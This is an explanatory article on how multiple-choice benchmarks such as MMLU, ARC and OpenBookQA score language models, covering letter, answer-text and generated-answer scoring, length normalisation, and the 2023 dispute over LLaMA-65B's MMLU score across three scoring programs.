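# How multiple-choice benchmarks for language models are scored, and how ranking errors change the result

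## How a model's ranking of tokens becomes a benchmark score

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of writing to predict how a piece of text continues. It can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation by adding words to the text it receives. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in which each question has one correct option, and the score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

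Researchers like multiple choice because free-form answers are hard to score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem". A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. When a question has four options, a program only needs to find out which one the model chose.

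A language model gives probabilities for the next token, and the people who run a benchmark have to decide how to turn those probabilities into a choice. Several methods are reasonable, and which one they use can change whether the model gets a question right.

### From a prompt to a ranking

The text that goes into a model is its prompt. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or characters that the model reads and writes as single units. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used in *The Benchmark Illusion*, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

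For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a logit, the raw score of that token as a candidate for the next position. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little on its own. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as probable.

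Sorting the whole vocabulary by probability gives the full token ranking. Sorting by logit gives the same ranking, because softmax preserves order. To write an answer, software picks a token from the ranking, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always pick the top-ranked token, which is called greedy decoding.

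A model can also score a text that already exists. Software feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. In practice, programs add the logarithms instead, because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to handle well. The sum is called the log-likelihood. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, it is −0.69 − 2.30, or about −3.0.

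### MMLU

The best-known multiple-choice benchmark for language models is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

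According to the 2020 paper, MMLU has 15,908 questions, of which 14,080 form the test set. The rest are used as solved examples or to tune settings. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope loads a test set of 14,042 questions, so one percentage point on MMLU is about 140 questions.

In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the three smaller versions scored close to chance. The test is now too easy for the leading models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several have passed 90%, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without an MMLU score. MMLU remains useful for smaller models, and developers who compress a model to save memory often run it to check that compression hasn't harmed the model's performance.

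### Three ways to find the model's choice

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, the real question with its options marked A to D, and the word "Answer:", in that order. A prompt with solved examples is called a few-shot prompt. The program then used letter scoring, which means it looked up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and counted the most probable one as the model's answer.

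Answer-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, leaves the options out of the prompt. The program appends the full text of each option to the question, computes the option's log-likelihood, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) gives formulas for both methods. Its answer-text formula divides each option's log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the option, because each extra token lowers the sum and an option's length and wording therefore affect its score.

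In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and a program looks for the chosen option in it, using an extraction rule that defines what counts as a choice. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes an MMLU test with a strict rule that reads only the first token of the reply and marks the question wrong if that token is not A, B, C or D. Other rules search the whole reply for a phrase such as "the answer is". Biderman and colleagues warn that one search pattern rarely suits every model. They argue that without the rule and the raw replies, nobody can tell whether a model lacked the answer or put it in an unexpected form.

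Letter scoring and answer-text scoring need the model's probabilities, which many companies do not reveal, so the choice of method often depends on access. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, therefore scores open models by log-likelihood and closed models by their written answers, so a score gap between the two groups may partly reflect the difference in method. The choice also depends on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text and may never write a usable answer, so Biderman and colleagues consider log-likelihood particularly useful for base models. They point out that for a chat model, which has been further trained to follow instructions and converse, the written answer is closer to what users get.

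Letter scoring and answer-text scoring both produce an option ranking, which orders only the answer options by whatever score the benchmark gives them. Generated-answer scoring with greedy decoding depends on the full token ranking at every position in the reply.

### One question, three sets of probabilities

Suppose a chat model receives a four-option question whose correct answer is C. The most probable next token is "The", with probability 0.40, because the model tends to open with something like "The correct answer is". C has probability 0.25, A has 0.20, B has 0.05 and D has 0.02, and many other tokens share the remaining 0.08.

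Letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, picks C because it has the highest (0.25, against 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02), and marks the question correct. Greedy decoding starts with the most probable token overall, which is "The". If the extraction rule reads only the first token, it finds no letter and marks the question wrong.

Storing the model in a more compact form or rewording the prompt might change the probabilities a little. In one version, A rises to 0.23 and C falls to 0.22. In another, "The" falls to 0.27 and C rises to 0.35, and the many other tokens take up the remaining 0.03.

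| Version | "The" | C | A | B | D | All others | Letter scoring | First written token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | C, correct | "The", wrong |
| A overtakes C | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | A, wrong | "The", wrong |
| C overtakes "The" | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 | C, correct | C, correct |

Suppose the correct answer is C, and a model ranks the token "The" above the option letters, which it ranks C, A, B, D. If A overtakes C, letter scoring marks the question wrong instead of right, but the written reply still opens with "The". If C overtakes "The" instead, the written answer becomes correct, but the letter score stays the same because the options are still ranked C, A, B, D.

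The two methods can give very different scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the correct letter is the most probable of the four, but the most probable token overall is "Zygote". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the top token is a valid letter. Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from Meta, scored 63.1% on MMLU by letter scoring but 6.4% by the top token of the whole vocabulary, because that token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of the questions. When it was a letter, it was correct about two times in three. The 6.4% therefore mostly reflects how the model starts its replies and is a poor measure of what it knows. Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B, whose top token was a letter on 85.9% of the questions, dropped only from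 68.9% to 61.7%.

A more lenient extraction rule would let the model finish its sentence, but the letter would then depend on a new set of probabilities, computed after "The correct answer is", and C may or may not rank first there. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring by probabilities with scoring by written answers on cybersecurity questions. The method changed the scores of eight out of ten models. The median gap was 2.8 percentage points and the largest was 40.9, so the choice of method hardly matters for most models but decides the result for a few.

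Some developers combine the methods. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an MMLU program that takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and, if that is not one of the four letters, uses the most probable letter instead. On the question above it picks C. This is nearly the same as letter scoring, because a letter that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also more probable than the other three letters. The two can differ only because the LFM2 program strips spaces and line breaks from the top token before checking whether it is a letter, and many vocabularies have a separate token for a letter with a space before it.

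### Why the other tokens have no effect on letter scoring

The logarithm of the softmax formula, written out for C and for A, is:

$$\log P(C) = z_C - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}$$

$$\log P(A) = z_A - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}$$

The long sum over the vocabulary is the same in both lines. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\log P(C) - \log P(A) = z_C - z_A$$

The difference between two letters' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so it doesn't depend on any other token's logit. The same derivation appears in work on other topics, such as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters.

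In the original question, C has probability 0.25 and A has 0.20, so C leads A by 0.22 in log-probability. Suppose the logit of "The" drops by 0.69 and all other logits stay the same. The weight of "The" in the softmax sum halves, the sum shrinks to 0.8 of its old size, and the probability of every other token rises by a quarter. C rises to about 0.31, A rises to 0.25, and "The" falls to 0.25. C is now the most probable token, so greedy decoding outputs it and the first-token rule scores the answer as correct instead of wrong. C is still 1.25 times as probable as A, and its lead in log-probability is still 0.22, because neither letter's logit changed. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) makes the general point that softmax can change a token's probability even when its logit stays fixed.

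Letter scoring marks the question correct if the logit of C is higher than the logits of the other three letters. The first-token rule requires it to be higher than the logit of every other token in the vocabulary, which for Qwen3-8B means 151,935 tokens. So a model that passes a question under the first-token rule also passes it under letter scoring, as long as the prompt is the same and both methods read the same four tokens. The reverse does not hold, which is why Llama-3.1-8B's score could fall so much under the first-token rule and could not have risen.

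Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared answer options with freely written replies. They pruned Qwen3-8B (removed part of its stored numbers to make it smaller) and asked it questions before and after. When asked "When were the Azores discovered?", the original model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote the vaguer "the 15th century", which they counted as wrong. The first token of the correct answer had slipped to third place in the full token ranking, but the correct option still came first among the four. On questions where the pruned model could still pick the correct answer from a list but no longer write it, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936, so a fall of two or three places was enough to lose the written answer.

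### Margins and flips

A ranking error occurs when a model ranks a wrong option above the correct one. How easily a small change can cause one depends on the margin, the gap between the two highest-ranked candidates. In the original question, the margin between the letters is 0.05 in probability, or 0.22 in log-probability. In the full token ranking, "The" leads C by 0.15 in probability, or 0.47 in log-probability. A reported margin should therefore include its unit and the list it comes from. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap in probability between the best and second-best answer options.

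They also popularised the word "flip" for a question on which a compressed model and its original get different verdicts. More generally, a flip is any item whose verdict changes between correct and incorrect while the question and the correct answer stay the same. A change from one wrong option to another is not a flip, because the verdict is still incorrect.

Most benchmarks give one point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, which *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) calls "number right scoring". Under this rule, the size of a ranking error doesn't affect the score. In the version where A overtakes C, C's lead over A in log-probability falls by 0.27, from 0.22 to −0.04, and the model loses the point. It would lose the same point if it had put a probability of 0.99 on A. On a question where C has a probability of 0.90 and A has 0.03, C leads by 3.40, so the same shift of 0.27 leaves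 it ahead by 3.13 and the score doesn't change.

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think that scoring answers only as right or wrong throws away useful information, because a model's preferences among the wrong options are systematic. They built a statistical model that uses the probabilities of all the options and fitted it to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. It predicted answers left out of the fitting more accurately than methods that use only whether each answer was right or wrong.

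Flips in opposite directions also cancel in the total, so two versions of a model can have the same accuracy but different answers. Flips are not spread evenly over a test. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) studied quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. For one of its two models, the original version gave its top choice a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. At least 86% of the flips in each of the four quantized versions were on those questions.

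## GPT-3: ranking answers by the likelihood of their full text

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 on MMLU by its answer letters. Earlier in 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, used a form of answer-text scoring on other multiple-choice questions, without showing the model the options or their letters. In the few-shot prompts, each solved example ended with the full text of its correct answer. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at once, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

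For most tests, the researchers compared the options' average log-likelihood per token. For ARC (school science exams), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and RACE (reading comprehension, from English exams in China), they instead divided the probability of each option by the probability the model gave the same words after only "Answer: " or "A: ", without the question. They did this because it raised scores on the development sets, the questions reserved for tuning.

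### Four formulas

Let $q$ be the prompt and $a$ an option with the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$. The plain sum is the option's log-likelihood:

$$S_{\text{sum}}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The per-token average divides by the number of tokens:

$$S_{\text{token}}(a) = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}(a)}{m}$$

The per-byte average divides by $B(a)$, the number of bytes a computer needs to store the option's text. An English letter takes one byte.

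$$S_{\text{byte}}(a) = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}(a)}{B(a)}$$

The fourth score subtracts the log of the option's unconditional probability, which is its probability after a neutral text $u$, such as "Answer:", instead of after the question.

$$S_{\text{uncond}}(a) = S_{\text{sum}}(a) - \log P(a \mid u)$$

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so this is the score OpenAI used for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE. It measures how much more probable the option becomes when the question is included. A stock phrase is fairly probable after "Answer:" alone, and the subtraction removes that advantage. The fourth score requires extra runs of the model, while the other three use only the log-likelihood.

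### One question under each formula

One OpenBookQA question is "Organisms require energy in order to do what?" The correct answer is "mature and develop", and one of the wrong options is "absorb light". The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

After the question, the model gives "absorb" a probability of 0.05, then "light" 0.40. For the other answer, it gives "mature" 0.02, then "and" 0.50, then "develop" 0.40. With only "Answer:" as the prompt, it gives "absorb light" 0.0005 and "mature and develop" 0.00002.

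| Score | "absorb light" (wrong) | "mature and develop" (correct) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −3.91 | −5.52 | wrong option |
| Per-token average | −1.96 | −1.84 | correct option |
| Per-byte average (12 and 18 bytes) | −0.326 | −0.307 | correct option |
| Minus unconditional log-likelihood | 3.69 | 5.30 | correct option |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but the question counts as wrong under the plain sum and correct under the other three scores.

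The per-token average also has a weakness, because it depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Another model might split "absorb" into "abs" and "orb" and still give the whole phrase a probability of 0.02. The wrong option's per-token score would then be −3.91 divided by 3, or −1.30, which is higher than the correct option's score. The per-byte scores would not change.

For this reason the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program that runs benchmarks, does not report the per-token average. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, wants two models that give every text the same likelihood to get the same score. The program's current documentation, lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, lists four accuracy scores for ranked options:

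- `acc` uses the plain sum.
- `acc_norm` divides by the number of characters.
- `acc_bytes` divides by the number of bytes.
- `acc_mutual_info` subtracts the unconditional log-likelihood.

EleutherAI's older explanation and Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, both describe `acc_norm` as a per-byte score. Per-byte and per-character scores are identical for plain English text, but they can differ when some options contain accented letters or mathematical symbols, which take more than one byte each.

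### Why the other tokens matter here

In letter scoring the softmax sum over the vocabulary cancels, because all the letters follow the same text. With full answers it cancels only for the first token of each option. "Absorb" and "mature" both follow the question, but "light" follows the question plus "absorb", and "and" follows the question plus "mature". The model computes new logits at each of these positions, and each set of logits has its own softmax sum. With $z$ for the logits after the question, the difference between the two options is:

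$$\begin{aligned} S_{\text{sum}}(\text{mature and develop}) - S_{\text{sum}}(\text{absorb light}) = {} & z_{\text{mature}} - z_{\text{absorb}} \\ & + \log P(\text{and} \mid q, \text{mature}) \\ & + \log P(\text{develop} \mid q, \text{mature and}) \\ & - \log P(\text{light} \mid q, \text{absorb}) \end{aligned}$$

The last three terms each contain a different sum over the whole vocabulary, so a word that appears in none of the options can change the result. For example, "into" might have a probability of 0.10 after "mature", as in "mature into adults". If its logit rises by 1.79 while every other logit stays the same, its weight grows sixfold and the softmax sum grows by half. The probability of "into" rises to 0.40, and the probability of "and" falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The correct option's log-likelihood drops to −5.93, or −1.98 per token, which is below the −1.96 of "absorb light", so the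 item flips from correct to incorrect.

### How much the formula changes published scores

*Arkios* (2026) reports results for a small English-Nepali model under two formulas. On the 2,376 questions of ARC Easy, with no solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 68.5% by the plain sum and 64.2% by the per-character average, a difference of about 100 questions. With ten solved examples, the per-character average gave the higher score, 73.5% against 72.5%. On ARC Challenge, the harder part of the test, the per-character average gave the higher score with and without examples. The paper also withdraws an earlier ARC Challenge score of 43.4%, which was measured on 500 questions with no record of the formula. The full test gave 41.6% by the per-character average, and the paper attributes the difference to the small sample.

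No formula gives the best score on every test. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas on 15 base models and ten tests: the plain sum, the per-token average, the per-character average, and division by the unconditional probability. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the per-character average gave the best score for all 15 models. On OpenBookQA, division by the unconditional probability was best for all 15. On ARC Challenge, division was best for ten models and the per-character average for the other five. *OLMES* therefore fixes one formula for each test. For most tests, this lowered the score by less than a percentage point compared with picking the best formula for each model separately.

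Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use more than one scoring formula. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) scores ARC Easy by the per-character average and ARC Challenge by dividing by the unconditional probability, as *OLMES* recommends. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the per-token average for story endings, the per-byte average for TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and letter scoring for OpenBookQA. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports both the plain sum and the per-token average for ARC Easy because the options differ in length.

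### Several wordings of one answer

Besides length, competition between different wordings of the same idea distorts the ranking. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a language model would be more likely to write "Bathtub", which is not on the list. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the probability that goes to "Bathtub" is not available to "Whirlpool bath". A wrong option can then rank first even if the model gives most of its probability to the right idea. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one particular wording of an idea.

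Another example asks for the most populous country in North America. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but if the option reads "U.S. of A.", a rarer wording of the same answer, it ranks "Canada" higher.

Their correction is a version of OpenAI's division. They divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short text suited to the test. For CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, this text is "? the answer is:". They named the score domain conditional pointwise mutual information. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more probable one thing becomes given another.

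Holtzman and colleagues tested the corrected score on 16 sets of questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and giving them no solved examples. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the sets for the largest GPT-3, and on 87% for the version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers stored in a model). The table gives the largest model's accuracy, in percent, on five of the sets.

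| Test | Plain sum | Per-token average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction raised the OpenBookQA score by almost 25 points over the plain sum, but it lowered the scores on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and that removing the advantage of common wording therefore removes useful evidence. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often odd enough that a model can detect them without comparing them with the passage. The correction also did not reliably help on BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no. For two of the four GPT-3 sizes, ranking "yes" and "no" without the question scored 62.2%, higher than any method that used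 the question.

To check that competing wordings were the cause, they used COPA, a test of cause and effect. A typical item is "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". They reversed the items, so the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Because the scored text was the same for both options, no wordings competed. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-likelihood from about −16 to about −20. In the reversed order, it stayed at about −12.

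If competing wordings were lowering the plain sum's accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one, and fell for three, including the two largest. The largest GPT-3 fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the corrected score reached 89.2% on the original items. Holtzman and colleagues think the reversed sentences are less natural, which may partly explain this. Still, the single example is much clearer than the overall result, and the correction may work partly for other reasons.

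### Probability on the listed options

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much harm competing wordings can do. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that other wordings could have taken. If it is smaller than the gap between the two highest-ranked options, competing wordings cannot have changed the model's choice:

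$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid q) < P(\text{highest option}) - P(\text{second-highest option})$$

In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other answers. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45.

When the prompt leaves out the answer options, their total probability is usually tiny, so the test rules out very little. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore showed the options to six models, on questions from MMLU, OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA. When the prompt listed the options under letters and included one solved example, every model assigned nearly all of its probability to the letters. For models trained to follow instructions, two solved examples were enough to rule out an effect of competing wordings on at least 95% of the questions in each benchmark.

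Accuracy did not always rise with the total probability of the listed options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, both trained to follow instructions, scored well only when the prompt included the options. Two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 called curie, scored best when the listed options had the least total probability. On MMLU, the rank correlation between total probability and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and −0.84 for curie, where 1 means the two always rise together and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

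Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effects of the options and the question separately. When they showed the models the MMLU options without the question, the options' total probability rose from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total probability by only 3 points but accuracy by about 12. The options make the models likely to use one of the listed wordings, and the question helps them pick the right one.

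Dividing by the unconditional probability always improved accuracy when the options were not in the prompt, but for the two strongest models it generally lowered accuracy when they were. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that dividing lowers the score of an option that would be a good answer to many different questions, even when it is the right answer, because its unconditional probability is high. They recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and dividing for base models, and listing the options by letter without dividing for models that follow instructions.

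### Questions that need the other options

Some questions make little sense unless the options are visible. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with the option "puppy". A puppy has more mass than a chicken and less than a horse, so nobody can judge the option by itself. The model has to do so when answer-text scoring includes only the question in the prompt. Borchmann estimated that 21% of ARC Easy questions and 31% of ARC Challenge questions are "hardly answerable in separation". These figures are rough because Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions, and it counted any question that asks for the "best" description or title as one that needs the other options.

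Borchmann then ran the same models both ways. Scoring each option's text separately, with the harness's `acc_norm`, gave Llama 3.1 70B 64% on ARC Challenge. Showing all the options together and comparing their letters gave 93%. The model's score on ARC Easy rose from 84% to 98%, so the gap between the two parts of ARC shrank from 20 points to 5. On OpenBookQA, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 47% to 96%, above the human score of 92%.

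The missing comparison between options cannot explain the whole increase. Qwen 2.5 32B gained 35 points on ARC Challenge, from 59% to 94%, but Borchmann counted only 31% of questions as needing the other options. Borchmann's second method shows the options and scores letters instead of the options' text. Letters don't differ in length or wording, so this removes the problems that the formulas try to correct. The gain also depends on the model, because weak models often cannot use letters.

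The change in scoring method has made progress look faster than it was. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an increase of 35.5 points. Borchmann's reruns indicate that Meta scored each option separately for Llama 2 and showed all the options for Llama 3. When both models were scored the same way, the increase was 6.8 points with the options scored separately and 11.7 points with all of them shown.

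Benchmarks from 2026 still use length-normalised scoring. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* has 1,500 questions with three options each, and for open models it ranks the options by average log-likelihood per token, so that a short option such as "(0,0)" has no unfair advantage over "no stationary points". The test used the EleutherAI harness, which has no built-in per-token score, so the paper leaves it unclear whether the program divided by tokens or by characters.

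CompMath-MCQ describes the open models' prompt as the question statement, while the closed models were given the question with all three options. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, and the best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90.9%. Some of the questions may be hard to answer without the options, which could account for the 1.5-point gap.

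## The MMLU score of LLaMA-65B: one test, three scoring programs

Programs that score the same benchmark often differ in several ways, not only in the formula for ranking options. In 2023, these differences caused a public dispute over LLaMA-65B, the largest of the models that Meta had released that February. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported an MMLU score of 63.4% with five solved examples in the prompt. The model's score was about 15 points lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked above LLaMA-65B there.

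In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, one user wondered whether Meta's researchers were hiding some of their settings or had a bug, and another pointed out that the paper mentions custom prompts without showing them. But at least one user had already reproduced the published score with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), Stanford's collection of benchmark programs, so the model was unlikely to be the problem. The engineer who had run MMLU for Meta then posted the prompt format, and Hugging Face ran eight base models through three scoring programs to find out why the scores differed.

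### Prompts and scoring rules

The three programs were the MMLU researchers' original code, HELM, and the January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used. Each put five solved examples in the prompt, followed by the question, the options marked A to D, and the word "Answer:". The wording around these parts differed slightly.

| Program | Opening line | Before the question | Before the options |
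|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Names the subject | Nothing | Nothing |
| HELM | Names the subject, with one extra space | "Question:" | Nothing |
| Harness | None | "Question:" | "Choices:" |

The programs also got answers from the model in different ways. The original code, which Meta's team had adapted, uses letter scoring, the method Hendrycks and colleagues applied to GPT-3.

HELM had the model write its next token and compared that token with the correct letter. If the model wrote anything else, it got no point, even if the correct letter was more probable than the other three letters.

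The harness computed the log-likelihood of each complete answer line, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", and picked the line with the highest total, with or without a correction for length.

In the earlier question, the correct answer is C and the next-token probabilities are 0.40 for "The", 0.25 for C and 0.20 for A. Letter scoring marks the question correct, and HELM's rule marks it wrong. For the harness, suppose the model gives the rest of the line a probability of 0.50 after "C" and 0.80 after "A", perhaps because A's wording is more ordinary. Line C then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, and line A has 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The harness picks A and marks the question wrong, although the model ranks the letter C above A.

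Sources disagree about exactly what the old harness scored. Hugging Face describes it as the letter followed by the text. In the forum thread, a contributor writing for the harness gives the example of a question whose correct option was "B. 4", where the original code's target was "B" and the harness's was only the text, "4". Biderman and colleagues also describe the old format as the answer text without the letter. They call it "Hybrid" because the prompt shows lettered options but the program scores their text. If they are right, the probabilities of the letters had no direct effect on the harness score.

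### Scores and rankings

The table gives each model's MMLU accuracy in percent, with its rank among the eight models in brackets.

| Model | HELM | Harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) | 63.6 (1) |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) | 58.4 (2) |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) | 55.8 (3) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) | 47.0 (4) |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) | 35.1 (5) |
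| Falcon-7B | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) | 25.4 (8) |
| RedPajama-7B | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) | 26.9 (6) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) | 26.2 (7) |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points under HELM and by 7.8 under the original code, but trailed it by 3.9 under the harness. The order of LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B also reversed, as did that of LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B. The other changes involved Falcon-7B, which ranked above RedPajama-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B under HELM and the harness but below both under the original code.

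The table shows that the order of the models can change. One user in the forum thread had argued that the absolute score doesn't matter because every model gets the same prompt, so the order stays the same. The contributor from the harness side also thought the difference shouldn't matter, but added that if it did, it would be "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

The harness also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 38 points under HELM and the original code to 19. The strongest models lost many points and the weakest gained some. GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's own model, scored close to random guessing under HELM and the original code but reached 33.3% under the harness.

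HELM and the original code agreed to within a point for most models, as one would expect if the five solved examples had taught the models to answer with a letter. Yet HELM's score was higher for five of the eight models. This could not happen on the same prompt if both programs read the same four letter tokens, because any question a model gets right under HELM's rule is also right under letter scoring. Other differences, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the examples, must therefore have raised HELM's score. They added at least 2.4 points, or about 340 questions, to Falcon-7B's HELM score.

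Hugging Face did not name a best method. One option was to use the program with the highest average score, which Hugging Face took to be the original code, although HELM's average in the table is slightly higher (42.6% against 42.3%). But Hugging Face thought letter scoring might help weak models too much, because it restricts the model to four answers.

Because the three programs differed in both prompt and scoring rule, the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Biderman and colleagues later tested five base models with no solved examples, keeping the prompt the same and changing only what the program scored. Mistral-7B got 48.3% on MMLU when the program scored the answer text and 58.6% when it scored the letter. Scoring the letter instead of the text also raised Mixtral-8x7B from 59.7% to 67.1% and Llama-2-7B from 39.8% to 41.3%, but it lowered Falcon-7B from 29.1% to 25.4% and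 GPT-NeoX-20B from 27.6% to 24.5%. The five models stayed in the same order, but Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-2-7B doubled, from 8.5 points to 17.3.

Biderman and colleagues read some of GPT-NeoX-20B's replies and concluded that it failed to follow the lettered format, even though it did well on other tests when they scored the answer text. They write that if letter scoring had been the standard from the start, they might have decided their training data was bad and spent a long time looking for a fault that did not exist.

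### The correction

Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code. With the new version, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%, the same as in Meta's paper, and LLaMA-7B scored 32.2%, below the paper's 35.1%.

Users discussed a second fault in another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. The harness split the prompt and the answer into tokens in a way that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. Biderman and colleagues explain that when a program tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and then joins them, the tokens may differ from those the model would get from the whole text. One user estimated that a later version of the harness raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average, and put LLaMA-65B at 63.7%. Another user noted that the problem affected only LLaMA models.

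After the harness adopted both changes, Hugging Face updated the leaderboard and closed the issue. In July 2023, the leaderboard's team wrote in *MMLU blog post discussion*, a thread opened by thomwolf, that it was re-running all LLaMA-based models.

Some scores still differed afterwards. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user who ran the leaderboard's stated version of the harness got 35.6% for LLaMA-7B, while the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. The team replied that it was investigating a small discrepancy for LLaMA models.

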